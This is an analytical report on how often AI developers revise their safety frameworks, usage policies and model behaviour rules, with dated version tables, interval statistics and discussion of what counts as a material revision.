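# How Often Long-Horizon AI Safety Commitments and Near-Term AI Policies Are Revised

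## The documents compared and how revisions are counted

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), and governments that regulate or promote it, publish documents on how they intend to handle it. Some of these documents concern systems that do not exist yet. For instance, a company may promise to stop training a future model if it cannot contain the dangers. Others govern what people may do with a chatbot today. People often expect the long-term promises to stay unchanged while the technology moves past them, and the everyday rules to change too often for anyone to follow. Testing this requires dated versions of the documents and a rule for what counts as a revision. It also requires a way to tell whether a clause still suits the systems it covers, which is harder.

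### Four kinds of document

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on severe risks from its most capable models. The developer names the dangerous abilities it tests for and sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which it must strengthen its safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reproduces one of OpenAI's thresholds, the ability to give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI undertakes not to deploy a model that reaches this threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. Developers write their own frameworks and commit themselves to following them, though a California law, Senate Bill 53, now also requires large developers to publish one and comply with it. Developers write these frameworks with future models in mind. Anthropic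 (2023), the developer of the Claude models, wrote in its first framework that the commitments mainly concerned future, more powerful versions of Claude and did not affect current uses. It thought the most demanding commitments might start to matter within a year or two.

A usage policy is a company's list of what customers may and may not do with its models. The company writes the rules, and customers must follow them, often without signing anything. *The Governance of Intimacy* (2026), a study of six romantic-companion platforms, found that several operators treat continued use as consent to new terms. Under the terms for the chatbot Grok, changing the effective date at the top of the page is sufficient notice for global users. Usage policies are near-term because they apply to whatever products are currently on sale.

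A model card, or system card, is a report that a developer publishes with a model, describing its abilities, tests and safeguards at release. The card is not binding, although companies sometimes make commitments when they launch a model. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic (2026) committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI publishes its test findings with each frontier model, so a new model usually gets a new document and the old one stays unchanged.

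A government AI strategy sets aims for several years ahead and mostly instructs the government's own ministries and agencies. The United States' Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which is similar to a strategy, directed federal agencies to develop standards for AI safety and security (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025, *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*). Such a document affects companies largely through what the agencies then do.

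### How safety frameworks arose

Safety frameworks are the youngest of the four. The idea came from ARC Evals, the group that later became METR. Its September 2023 post, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, proposed that a developer state what level of AI ability it can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue. The post also asked developers to ensure that the policy itself would not be changed "in a rushed or opaque way". Anthropic had published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, a few days earlier with ARC Evals' help, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*.

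Before the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the UK government encouraged developers to publish their safety policies, a request it set out in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). In December, OpenAI (2023) published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, which it called "a living document". *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study that collected the published versions of every developer's framework, dates Google DeepMind's first framework to 17 May 2024.

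Four days later, on the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the signatories, including China's Zhipu.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Each company committed to publishing a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Under the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a company must set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable and, in the extreme, must not develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the risk below them. The signatories expected their approaches to change and promised to explain publicly what changed and why.

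Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve published frameworks. Its index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, also lists six signatories without a published framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu, so those companies have no revisions to count.

### What counts as a revision

A safety framework can contain both long-term and near-term commitments, so comparing frameworks with usage policies would not cleanly separate the two. In its first framework, Anthropic promised to pause training whenever its models' abilities outpaced its safety measures, a situation that might arise years later or never. In the same document, it committed to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of training effort that counts better methods as well as more computing power), to maintain a usage policy, and to publish model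 cards.

Other clauses were deliberately left blank. Anthropic ranked models by "AI safety levels" but declined to define the fourth, because definitions written so early "would almost certainly not stand the test of time". It promised to define level four before training any level-three model. Such a promise cannot become outdated the way a numerical threshold can, although Anthropic could miss the deadline.

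The single clause is therefore often the better unit of comparison, and Zhu's study shows how much the choice matters. Zhu traces each commitment from one version to the next and calls a change material if it alters at least one of six things:

- the scope of the commitment;
- its threshold or trigger;
- who must act;
- how strong the obligation is ("will" against "may", for example);
- what the developer discloses;
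- what follows from a given test result.

Between versions 2.2 and 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, 60 of the 69 commitments that Zhu traced changed materially, and the company added 26 new ones. Between versions 3.0 and 3.1, 56 of 61 commitments stayed the same, four became weaker, and one was new. Each update counts as one revision if revisions are counted by version.

This report distinguishes three kinds of revision. A rewrite replaces a document's structure or central promise, as version 3.0 did. An amendment changes particular clauses. A cosmetic edit changes layout, links or wording without changing any duty or permission. For example, Google DeepMind once replaced its file to correct the spelling of a contributor's surname.

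Readers can disagree about which changes are amendments and which are cosmetic edits. Anthropic described the two main changes in version 3.1 as clarifications that did not significantly alter the substance, and the rest as small edits for style and clarity. Zhu found five material changes in the same revision. Both descriptions can be honest, since a change can be material to one commitment and minor for the policy as a whole, but a publisher's own label is not enough to classify a change. Zhu's coding is also open to question, because language models did much of it and no second person coded the texts independently, although repeated runs agreed closely on which changes were material.

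The safe way to count revisions is to compare texts and ignore labels, because version numbers and "last updated" dates can suggest a revision that didn't happen or miss one that did. The UK government updated its page for the Seoul commitments on 7 February 2025 to add new signatories, without changing any duty in the text. In March 2025, Meta replaced its framework file but kept the label 1.1. Among other edits, it deleted "match or" from the statement of which models the framework covers, so a model that only equaled the best existing ones was no longer covered. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced without a new label.

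Old versions of operational policies, the rules that apply to products and users now, are often hard to get. Of the six companion platforms in *The Governance of Intimacy*, only Grok's offers earlier versions of its terms, so researchers turn to web archives. Tao and colleagues recovered 74 versions of privacy policies from providers of language models, paired each sentence with its closest match in the next version, and sorted 3,463 edits into additions, deletions and modifications. Archives take snapshots at irregular times, so two edits made close together can look like one, and a count built this way is a minimum.

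Raw revision counts are also hard to compare between companies. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026), which compares the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, xAI and OpenAI, finds that some companies write specific clauses on a subject where others have only a few vague ones. Vague text needs fewer amendments, so a low count may only reflect vague drafting.

### Intervals, rates and ages

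The comparisons below use four measures. The revision interval is the number of days between two successive versions. Revisions per year is the number of revisions divided by the length of the period observed, in years. Age is the number of days, on a stated date, since the current version took effect. The fourth measure is the number of major models a developer releases under one version, which tracks the pace of the technology instead of calendar time. For example, Anthropic released both Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 while version 2.2 was in force.

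An average interval can mislead badly when revisions come in bursts. Take an invented document with six versions:

| Version | Date | Days since the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 March 2023 | – |
| 2 | 1 March 2025 | 731 |
| 3 | 31 March 2025 | 30 |
| 4 | 30 April 2025 | 30 |
| 5 | 30 May 2025 | 30 |
| 6 | 29 June 2025 | 30 |

The publisher made no changes for two years and then five in four months. Neither average shows this pattern. The mean interval of 170 days suggests about two revisions a year, and the median of 30 days suggests one a month. If the publisher has made no changes since, the latest version is 524 days old on 5 December 2026, but the mean and median stay the same because both use only completed intervals. The yearly rate reflects the gap only if the count runs to that date, which lowers it from 2.1 revisions a year to 1.3. Most developers have produced only a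 handful of versions per document, so it is better to print the intervals themselves beside any average.

### Old or stale, revision or churn

None of these measures shows whether a document still works. A clause is stale when its thresholds, tests or assumptions no longer fit the systems it governs, and its age alone does not determine when that happens.

In September 2023, Anthropic committed to getting its board's approval for changes to its policy, after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and to recording each change in the document before acting on it. Version 2.2, from May 2025, contained nearly the same procedure. Models changed a great deal in those twenty months, but the procedure did not become outdated because it doesn't depend on anything about them.

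In version 3.0, published in February 2026, Anthropic tied the threshold for automated AI research to AI that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Readers noticed that this could mean either a doubled rate of progress in what AI systems can do or doubled productivity among researchers. A model might meet the second description long before the first. Anthropic reworded the clause after 37 days to specify the first meaning. The threshold had been a poor fit from the day it appeared, so it had not become outdated, but anyone judging it by age alone would have missed the problem.

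Likewise, frequent revision is churn only if the changes do not improve how well the document fits what it governs, and the rewording of that threshold did improve it. A company that renamed the headings of its usage policy every month would be producing churn, even if it carefully recorded each change.

Fit can also be misjudged, because a developer can close a gap between its policy and its practice by relaxing the policy. In 2024 Anthropic completed a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and in the next version of the policy it extended the interval to six months. Anthropic said the longer interval would avoid rushed, lower-quality testing, which is a fair argument about method, but models were not improving any more slowly. Whether the new interval fits better depends on how much more capable a model can become in six months, not on how reliably the company meets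 the deadline.

The hypothesis is that long-horizon commitments become outdated and that near-term rules change often with little cause. The first part would be weakened if long-horizon clauses still fit the models in use, or if developers updated those that no longer fit before the next major release. The second would be weakened if near-term rules seldom changed, or if they changed mostly in response to a new product, law or incident.

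Long-horizon safety commitments can be revised more often than near-term policies. Anthropic issued five versions of its safety framework in 2026, while OpenAI has changed its usage policies about once a year since 2023. The comparison also depends on which documents are chosen. OpenAI's privacy policy, which is just as near-term as its usage policies, went through 22 versions between February 2021 and June 2025 by Tao and colleagues' count, or about one every two and a half months. Nor do five versions in a year show that a framework is up to date, since a developer can amend one clause five times and leave an outdated threshold unchanged.

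## Version histories of company safety frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which have the three oldest safety frameworks, all publish dates for their versions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a changelog at the back with nine dated versions, and the first eight dates match those on the web page where Anthropic announces updates. Google DeepMind lists four versions on its safety page. The first page of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reads "Version 2" and gives 15 April 2025 as the date of the last update. The only earlier version is the beta of December 2023.

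| Developer | Version | Date | Days since the previous version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | – |
| Anthropic | 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 392 |
| Anthropic | 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 167 |
| Anthropic | 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 44 |
| Anthropic | 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 286 |
| Anthropic | 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | 37 |
| Anthropic | 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | 27 |
| Anthropic | 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 27 |
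| Anthropic | 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | 43 |
| OpenAI | Beta | 18 December 2023 | – |
| OpenAI | 2 | 15 April 2025 | 484 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | – |
| Google DeepMind | 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | 263 |
| Google DeepMind | 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | 230 |
| Google DeepMind | 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | 207 |

The companies date their versions differently. Anthropic gives the date a version takes effect, and its own rules require it to publish the text by that date. OpenAI gives the date of the last update, and Google DeepMind gives a date without explaining what it marks. A discrepancy of a few days hardly matters for an interval of 230 days, but it would for one of 27.

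The next table summarizes the intervals up to 5 December 2026, assuming that the latest version in the first table was still in force on that day.

| Developer | Revisions | Mean interval (days) | Median interval (days) | Age of latest version (days) | Revisions per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 8 | 128 | 43.5 | 150 | 2.5 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 233 | 230 | 232 | 1.2 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 484 | 484 | 599 | 0.3 |

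Anthropic's mean interval between revisions is about three times its median because its revisions come in bursts. Before February 2026, the company had revised its policy three times in 29 months. It then issued five versions in 134 days. Since the board has to approve each change, it must have approved about one a month that spring. Version 3.4 has now been in place for 150 days, longer than the whole burst. Someone forecasting from the median interval in July would have predicted three more versions by now.

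Google DeepMind has revised its framework at much more regular intervals. Each interval was a little shorter than the one before, but version 3.1 has already lasted longer than either of the two versions before it. Three intervals are too few to tell whether the regularity reflects a schedule or a coincidence.

All three companies describe their frameworks as unfinished. Anthropic and OpenAI both use the phrase "living document", and Google DeepMind promises to keep developing its framework as it identifies new risks. But Anthropic has revised its framework about seven times as often as OpenAI, so the phrase is almost no help in predicting when the next version will appear.

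### Rewrites and amendments

Most of the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI comes from amendments. If only rewrites count, the two companies look alike.

Anthropic has rewritten its safety policy twice. Version 2.0 redefined an "AI safety level" from a class of models to a set of safeguards, and organized the policy around capability thresholds and the safeguards each one requires. Version 3.0 changed more, and Anthropic calls it a "comprehensive rewrite". GovAI, a research institute on AI governance, describes the policy as "substantially updated" in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 2.0 came 392 days after the original, and version 3.0 came 497 days after version 2.0.

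OpenAI's only revision came after 484 days, between those two figures. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented it as an update with "targeted improvements", but the change in structure is enough to make it a rewrite. The company reduced its capability levels to two, High and Critical, and sorted the risks it tracks into new categories. An outside commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, also called it a rewrite and judged the new structure more sensible than the old.

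The resemblance is weaker than it appears from the numbers, because it depends on only three intervals and on how version 2.0 is classified. In that version, Anthropic kept its central promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. If only changes to that promise count, there has been one rewrite, 889 days after the policy first appeared. OpenAI's current text has also already lasted longer than any of the three intervals, so its second rewrite will have taken longer too.

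Judging by its version numbers, Google DeepMind would rank ahead of both. Whole-number versions usually indicate rewrites, so versions 2.0 and 3.0 would mean the company rewrote its framework twice in 493 days. Confirming this would require comparing the texts.

Anthropic has made six amendments to its safety framework, some of them very small, and OpenAI has made none. Anthropic's version 2.2 changed one footnote, narrowing the group of insiders against whom the company must protect its models. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust more power over outside reviews. The revision dates alone don't show that the first change loosened a duty while the second strengthened oversight.

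Some amendments corrected earlier wording. Anthropic reworded the threshold for automated AI research in both version 3.1 and version 3.4, and says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". When a company replaces its whole framework, some of the new wording will turn out to be unclear once people try to apply it. Anthropic's amendments did follow its rewrites, with two within seven months of version 2.0 and four within five months of version 3.0. But OpenAI also rewrote its framework and published no amendment afterwards. It may have found fewer faults or saved its corrections for the next rewrite, and the dates don't show which.

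Anthropic makes the smaller changes easier to check than the large ones. It publishes redlines (copies with every change marked) for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but its update page has none for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0. A redline may be of little use when nearly every line is new, but its absence is harder to excuse for 2.1, a short update in which Anthropic added one threshold, split another and withdrew a promise.

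### Whether OpenAI's new framework has appeared

According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because models were approaching or reaching the framework's Critical thresholds. The existing version was then 490 days old, almost exactly as old as the beta had been when OpenAI replaced it. OpenAI was vaguer in its own post that day, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), where it wrote that it "will evolve" the framework and gave no date.

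OpenAI does not seem to have published the new version by mid-November. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it announced that its model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and linked the words "Preparedness Framework" to the April 2025 announcement. It released the model two days later, and its *Safety overview* (2026) applies the same framework. At the end of September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI wrote that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", meaning structured safety documentation before each large training run. This framework may be the promised rewrite or a separate document.

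OpenAI's list of safety announcements, *Safety*, provides better evidence. Between 7 October and 9 November, it includes an updated Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave, but no new Preparedness Framework. OpenAI would probably have announced a new framework there too. *Managing frontier AI risk*, a further post from 18 November, has sections on research, internal use, public release and incidents, but none of its headings refers to a new framework. OpenAI may have released one in the last two weeks. If it has not, it has now spent 109 days on the rewrite it announced and is still selling models under the existing framework.

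On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) issued a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. The document does not count as a revision of the Preparedness Framework, because it left that framework in place and described it as the foundation of OpenAI's approach.

OpenAI's safety practices, meanwhile, changed considerably. By 18 August OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the models it planned to release. It had also put its largest planned run on hold and begun to require stronger isolation for any research task that executes code written by a model. It extended automated monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at or above a certain level of ability. None of these changes required a new version of the framework, so they do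 not appear in its version history, which shows no revision since April 2025.

A recent date can also make a framework look newer than it is, because a new version usually keeps old clauses. Axios reports that most of the Preparedness Framework dates back to 2023, though OpenAI reorganized so much of it in 2025 that this may be truer of the ideas than of the wording. Anthropic's version 3.4 dates from July 2026, but most of its text is from February, and its requirement of board approval goes back to 2023.

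### Models released under one version

The following counts of models are minimums, because they include only those that the companies name in the documents cited here.

| Framework in force | Days in force | Models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, beta | 484 | GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini, GPT-4.5 |
| OpenAI, version 2 | 599 so far | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Cyber |
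| Anthropic, version 1.0 | 392 | Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | 286 | Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 |

In April 2025, OpenAI listed the first four models and two agent products, Operator and deep research, as releases for which it had published findings under the beta. The eight models under version 2 come from the company's safety announcements and its index of system cards, *Deployment safety*. Both sources concentrate on recent releases, so GPT-5 and other models from 2025 are missing.

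The total depends on what counts as a major model. OpenAI documented GPT-6.1 Terra in an addendum to the system card for GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that it regards Terra as a variant. GPT-6 Cyber is a specialized model. Counting only new version numbers, and including GPT-5, gives at least five: GPT-5, 5.5, 5.6, 6 and 6.1. By either count, a text that OpenAI wrote when GPT-4.5 was among its newest models now governs systems well beyond that model.

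OpenAI had expected releases to speed up. It wrote in the 2025 announcement that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that its tests would have to keep pace. It was building automated tests for that purpose. Its only comment on the framework itself was that it expected to continue updating it.

There is less evidence for the other two developers. Anthropic mentions models on its update page only where they are relevant to the policy, so the true figures are certainly higher than two. Google DeepMind publishes safety results for Gemini 3 Pro on the same page as its version list, but does not match models to versions there.

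A version of a safety framework can cover many models without becoming outdated, though a long list of models is a reason to check it. Thresholds are meant to sort many models, and a framework that needed new ones for every release would be of little use as a commitment. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol at the High level for cybersecurity and could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. The same wording distinguished two successive models, and OpenAI tightened its security as a result.

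A short list of models under the current version can be just as misleading. Anthropic's count went back to zero when it issued version 3.2, although the amendment concerned outside reviewers and briefings and changed no thresholds. On this measure, frequent small amendments always make a framework look well matched to its models. Counting models since the last change to a particular threshold avoids this problem. Anthropic last revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons on 26 May 2026 and its threshold for automated AI research on 8 July. OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold has not changed since at least April 2025, a period that covers all eight models in the table.

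### The companies that have not revised

Most developers with a framework have no comparable history. The December 2025 index by METR divides the twenty Seoul signatories as follows.

| Status in December 2025 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Framework published and later updated | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI |
| Framework published, no update listed | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, NAVER, Nvidia |
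| No framework published | 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |
| A different kind of document | IBM, Samsung |

IBM summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. That leaves twelve frameworks, four of which had changed since publication. Besides the three developers already discussed, only xAI had revised its framework.

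The count of eight unrevised frameworks is probably too high, however. It includes Meta's, although Meta narrowed its framework's coverage in March 2025 without changing the version label. That would explain why the index lists no update. At most seven of the twelve still stood as first published, and the number may be lower because some of the other unlabeled replacements that Zhu found may also belong to these companies.

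The index is also a year old. Anthropic has issued five versions of its framework since METR compiled it, and Amazon, Microsoft or any of the other companies may have revised theirs.

Even if all seven frameworks were unchanged in December 2025, that would not prove neglect. A framework published just in time for the French summit was about ten months old when METR compiled its index, and ten months without a change was not unusual. Anthropic and OpenAI each took more than a year to make their first revision, though Google DeepMind took under nine months and xAI had also made one by then.

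The expectation that long-horizon commitments stay unchanged while the technology advances therefore fits the less-studied companies better than it fits Anthropic or Google DeepMind. How well it fits the less-studied companies depends on whether they revised their frameworks in 2026. A framework published for the French summit and not revised since would now be about 22 months old, older than any version in the first table has ever been.

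## Changelogs of usage policies and model behaviour rules

OpenAI used to change its rules for customers every few months. The changelog at the end of its *Usage policies* (2026) has 14 entries, going back to February 2021.

| Date of entry | Days since the previous entry | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 26 February 2021 | – | Clarified that tweet and Instagram generators were not allowed |
| 12 March 2021 | 14 | Added detailed case-by-case requirements |
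| 4 August 2021 | 145 | Added information on code generation |
| 15 November 2021 | 103 | Added content guidelines and renamed the document |
| 19 January 2022 | 65 | Simplified the guidelines on copywriting and articles |
| 9 March 2022 | 49 | Reorganized the document around app review |
| 7 June 2022 | 90 | Reorganized it by category of application |
| 25 October 2022 | 140 | Let developers launch without waiting for approval |
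| 9 November 2022 | 15 | Stopped requiring developers to register applications |
| 15 February 2023 | 98 | Merged the use-case and content policies |
| 10 January 2024 | 329 | Made the rules clearer and more specific to each service |
| 29 January 2025 | 385 | Clarified prohibitions under applicable laws |
| 29 October 2025 | 273 | Adopted one set of rules for all products |
| 21 October 2026 | 357 | Changed rules on training other models, minors, high-stakes uses, national security and resale of access |

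The first ten entries came 80 days apart on average, and the four since then averaged 336 days apart. The longest early interval was 145 days, and the shortest later one was 273 days.

In 2021 and 2022, developers who built an application on OpenAI's models had to submit it for approval. OpenAI used the document to tell them what it would approve, so it had to cover each new kind of product, including tweet generators, code generation and copywriting tools. In October 2022 OpenAI let developers launch without waiting for approval. Two weeks later it stopped asking them to register their applications and said it would look for violations through automated and manual monitoring instead. The long intervals between revisions began after the merger of February 2023. OpenAI gives no reason for the slower pace in the changelog, but a company that no longer rules on each application has much less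 to publish.

Some entries also cover far larger changes than others. The January 2024 entry lists only clearer wording and service-specific guidance. EEDesignIt's *OpenAI Changes 'Military and Warfare' Usage Ban Wording* reports that the same update deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses, and that an OpenAI spokesperson explained the deletion as part of a move to universal principles that are easy to remember. OpenAI has clearly revised its usage policies less often since early 2023, but the total amount of change may not have fallen.

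### The changes effective 20 November 2026

OpenAI gave customers 30 days' notice of its latest usage policy revision. Its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) presents much of the revision as clarification of existing rules.

The longest new passage bars customers from using OpenAI's models or their outputs to produce training material for a model meant to replace OpenAI's. The ban covers training data, feedback such as scores and rankings, and the simulated environments in which models learn by trial and error. It applies even to someone who prepares the material but never trains the model. Research, benchmarking and product development remain allowed within those limits.

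OpenAI also reworded its rule on high-stakes uses. The previous version, *Usage policies* (2025), banned the automation of "high-stakes decisions" without human review in areas such as housing, credit and medicine. The new one bans the automation of high-stakes "actions", which include transactions and submissions as well as decisions. The change matters for AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) because the old wording might not have covered an agent that moves money or files an application without deciding anything about anyone. OpenAI calls the change a clarification, but by Zhu's criteria a wider scope is a material change.

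Under the last two requirements on the list, customers need OpenAI's approval to use its services for national security, intelligence or law enforcement, and businesses need it to give third parties direct access to OpenAI's models. An ordinary application with a model inside it does not need the second approval.

### Anthropic's usage policy

*Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) lists the five versions in Anthropic's public history by effective date.

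| Effective date | Days since the previous version |
|---|---|
| 15 September 2023 | – |
| 6 June 2024 | 265 |
| 26 June 2024 | 20 |
| 15 September 2025 | 446 |
| 12 November 2026 | 423 |

If the two versions from June 2024 count as one, Anthropic has revised the policy about every 13 months. That roughly fits Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), in which the company says it updates the policy each year. A copy of Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), as the document was then called, on Thomson Reuters' website is labelled "Version 1.4", so the public history probably leaves out some earlier versions.

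The first version of Anthropic's usage policy in this history took effect four days before the company's first safety framework. Since then, Anthropic has revised the framework twice as often as the usage policy. OpenAI, by contrast, has revised its usage policies four times since December 2023 and its safety framework once.

Anthropic explains its revisions in more detail than OpenAI does. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) cited rapid progress in agents, including its own Claude Code, and the risk that people would use them for cyberattacks. The update added a section on breaking into computers and networks, which the *Usage Policy* (2024) had covered in only two lines under the heading of privacy.

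Agents were a reason for the 2026 version too, because Claude had taken on longer and more independent work. Anthropic added rules for models connected to hardware that could hurt someone, such as vehicles, presses or medical devices. A qualified person must be able to stop the equipment at any time, and its limits on speed or force must not depend on the model's output. Anthropic had seen state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms use Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. It gathered its scattered rules on these operations into one section, and Rijo notes a new ban on planting misleading content for search engines and AI systems to pick up.

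The rules on politics have changed the most. In 2023 Anthropic barred businesses from political campaigning and lobbying. In June 2024 it barred every user from promoting a candidate, party or position. Users complained that such broad restrictions got in the way of policy research and civic education, so in 2025 Anthropic narrowed them to deceptive or disruptive uses and voter targeting. In 2026 it dropped the rule against personalized targeting. Anthropic also added automated journalism to its list of high-risk uses in 2024 and removed it in 2026.

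Anthropic added restrictions and then removed them, which could look like churn. Anthropic says it began with a broad ban because nobody knew how AI-generated content would affect elections, and narrowed the ban as it learned more. If so, the revised policy suited the risks better. A skeptic could answer that Anthropic lifted the restrictions because customers wanted it to. The new section on deceptive campaigns gives Anthropic's account some support, because the company spelled out the rules against abuse it had observed while relaxing the general ones.

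New laws have prompted changes too, although it is harder to match a law to a clause. OpenAI mentions "applicable laws" in its January 2025 entry without naming any. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a law firm's commentary on the October 2025 revision, finds that OpenAI's rule on professional advice resembles Anthropic's from two months earlier. The rule also fits new state laws on AI in health care, such as California's Assembly Bill 3030. The firm describes the companies as keeping in line with the law but does not show that a particular statute caused the change.

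OpenAI and Anthropic both faced the copying of their models, but only OpenAI rewrote its rule at length. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes covert campaigns, often run through networks of fraudulent accounts, to extract a model's abilities and reproduce them in another. Anthropic is concerned that developers release the copies without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI gives the same reason in its new section. But Anthropic had already banned the use of Claude's outputs to train other models in September 2023, and its current *Usage Policy* has nearly the same line with the words "model distillation" added. The clause is more than three years old and still covers the behavior it was meant to cover, but enforcement was weak. Anthropic has put its effort into technical defenses instead, and early evidence suggests that these cut the amount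 of data taken by 90 to 99 percent.

Neither company has revised its usage policy often since 2023, and most of the changes were responses to a new product, a law or a pattern of misuse. This is evidence against the idea that near-term rules change often and for little reason, at least for these two documents.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

The companies also publish rules for the models themselves. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, describes how its models should follow instructions, resolve conflicts between them and respond to dangerous requests. When OpenAI released the second version, it said it would stop writing a blog post for every update, so a count of announcements may miss some updates. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* give dates for five updates since September 2025.

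| Date | Days since the previous update listed | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2025 | – | Added principles for agents and changed the order of authority between instructions |
| 27 October 2025 | 45 | Extended guidance on mental health and emotional reliance |
| 18 December 2025 | 52 | Added principles for users under 18 |
| 18 August 2026 | 243 | Clarified how models should relate to teenagers and removed outdated guidance |
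| 29 October 2026 | 72 | Reorganized the document around five values |

The average interval between revisions is 103 days, close to the usage policies' early pace. OpenAI revised the usage policies only twice in the same period.

According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), updates usually follow public feedback, problems found in testing, changes in other safety policies, or new abilities and products. OpenAI tries to describe behavior zero to three months ahead of the present in the document, an unusually precise horizon. By that standard, the 243-day interval was too long unless little changed, and OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol, among other models, in that time.

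At least one clause of the Spec became outdated. It advised models to show their work before answering problems that required calculation. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that this advice was for earlier models, and that newer ones learned the habit in training. In August it removed "outdated guidance for pre-reasoning models", which probably included the clause. If so, OpenAI left the clause in place for almost five months after describing it as unnecessary. The delay was probably harmless, because the newer models already showed their work.

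Readers disagreed about the size of the October 2026 update to OpenAI's Model Spec. The update organized the Spec around five core values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also dropped most of the detailed guidance on style. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, called it a rewrite, which is accurate given the new structure. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two texts line by line and found the new Spec "philosophically and practically similar" to the old one.

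### Whether the fast-changing rules moved elsewhere

The long intervals between revisions of OpenAI's usage policies began after February 2023, and the Model Spec did not exist until 2024, so moving fast-changing rules into the Spec cannot explain why the slowdown began. It might still explain some of the slower pace since then, but the two documents govern different things, since the usage policies limit what customers do and the Spec describes what the model does.

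Still, OpenAI has tended to address new subjects in the Spec first. It added principles for agents in September 2025 and extended the usage policies from high-stakes decisions to actions 13 months later. It added principles for teenagers in December 2025 and clarified the corresponding part of the usage policies ten months later. Because OpenAI can update the Spec every few months, it can leave changes to the usage policies for their yearly revision. Two examples are limited evidence, but they suggest that OpenAI now relies partly on the Spec to keep up with new products.

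Help pages and separate terms now also contain some of Anthropic's usage rules. In 2023 its usage policy was self-contained. By June 2024 the policy referred organizations with products for minors to additional guidelines in a help article, as it still does. The current policy also relies on a list of supported regions, a policy for software directories, and two programs, each with its own eligibility criteria, through which security and life-science researchers can apply for adjusted safeguards. In 2025 Anthropic published examples of prohibited uses of agents in a help article and said that they did not replace the policy.

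The article on minors matters more because organizations must comply with it, and Anthropic could change those duties without issuing a new version of the usage policy. In its legal index, Anthropic promises to email customers when it updates the usage policy, the supported regions or any of several contracts, but it does not list help articles there.

OpenAI's *Terms & policies* similarly includes separate terms for advertising, financial services and a payment wallet. In August 2026, OpenAI used its *Changelog* for developers, which is separate from the changelog of its usage policies, to announce two levels of access for approved cybersecurity defenders. Someone who followed only the usage policies would have missed the announcement.

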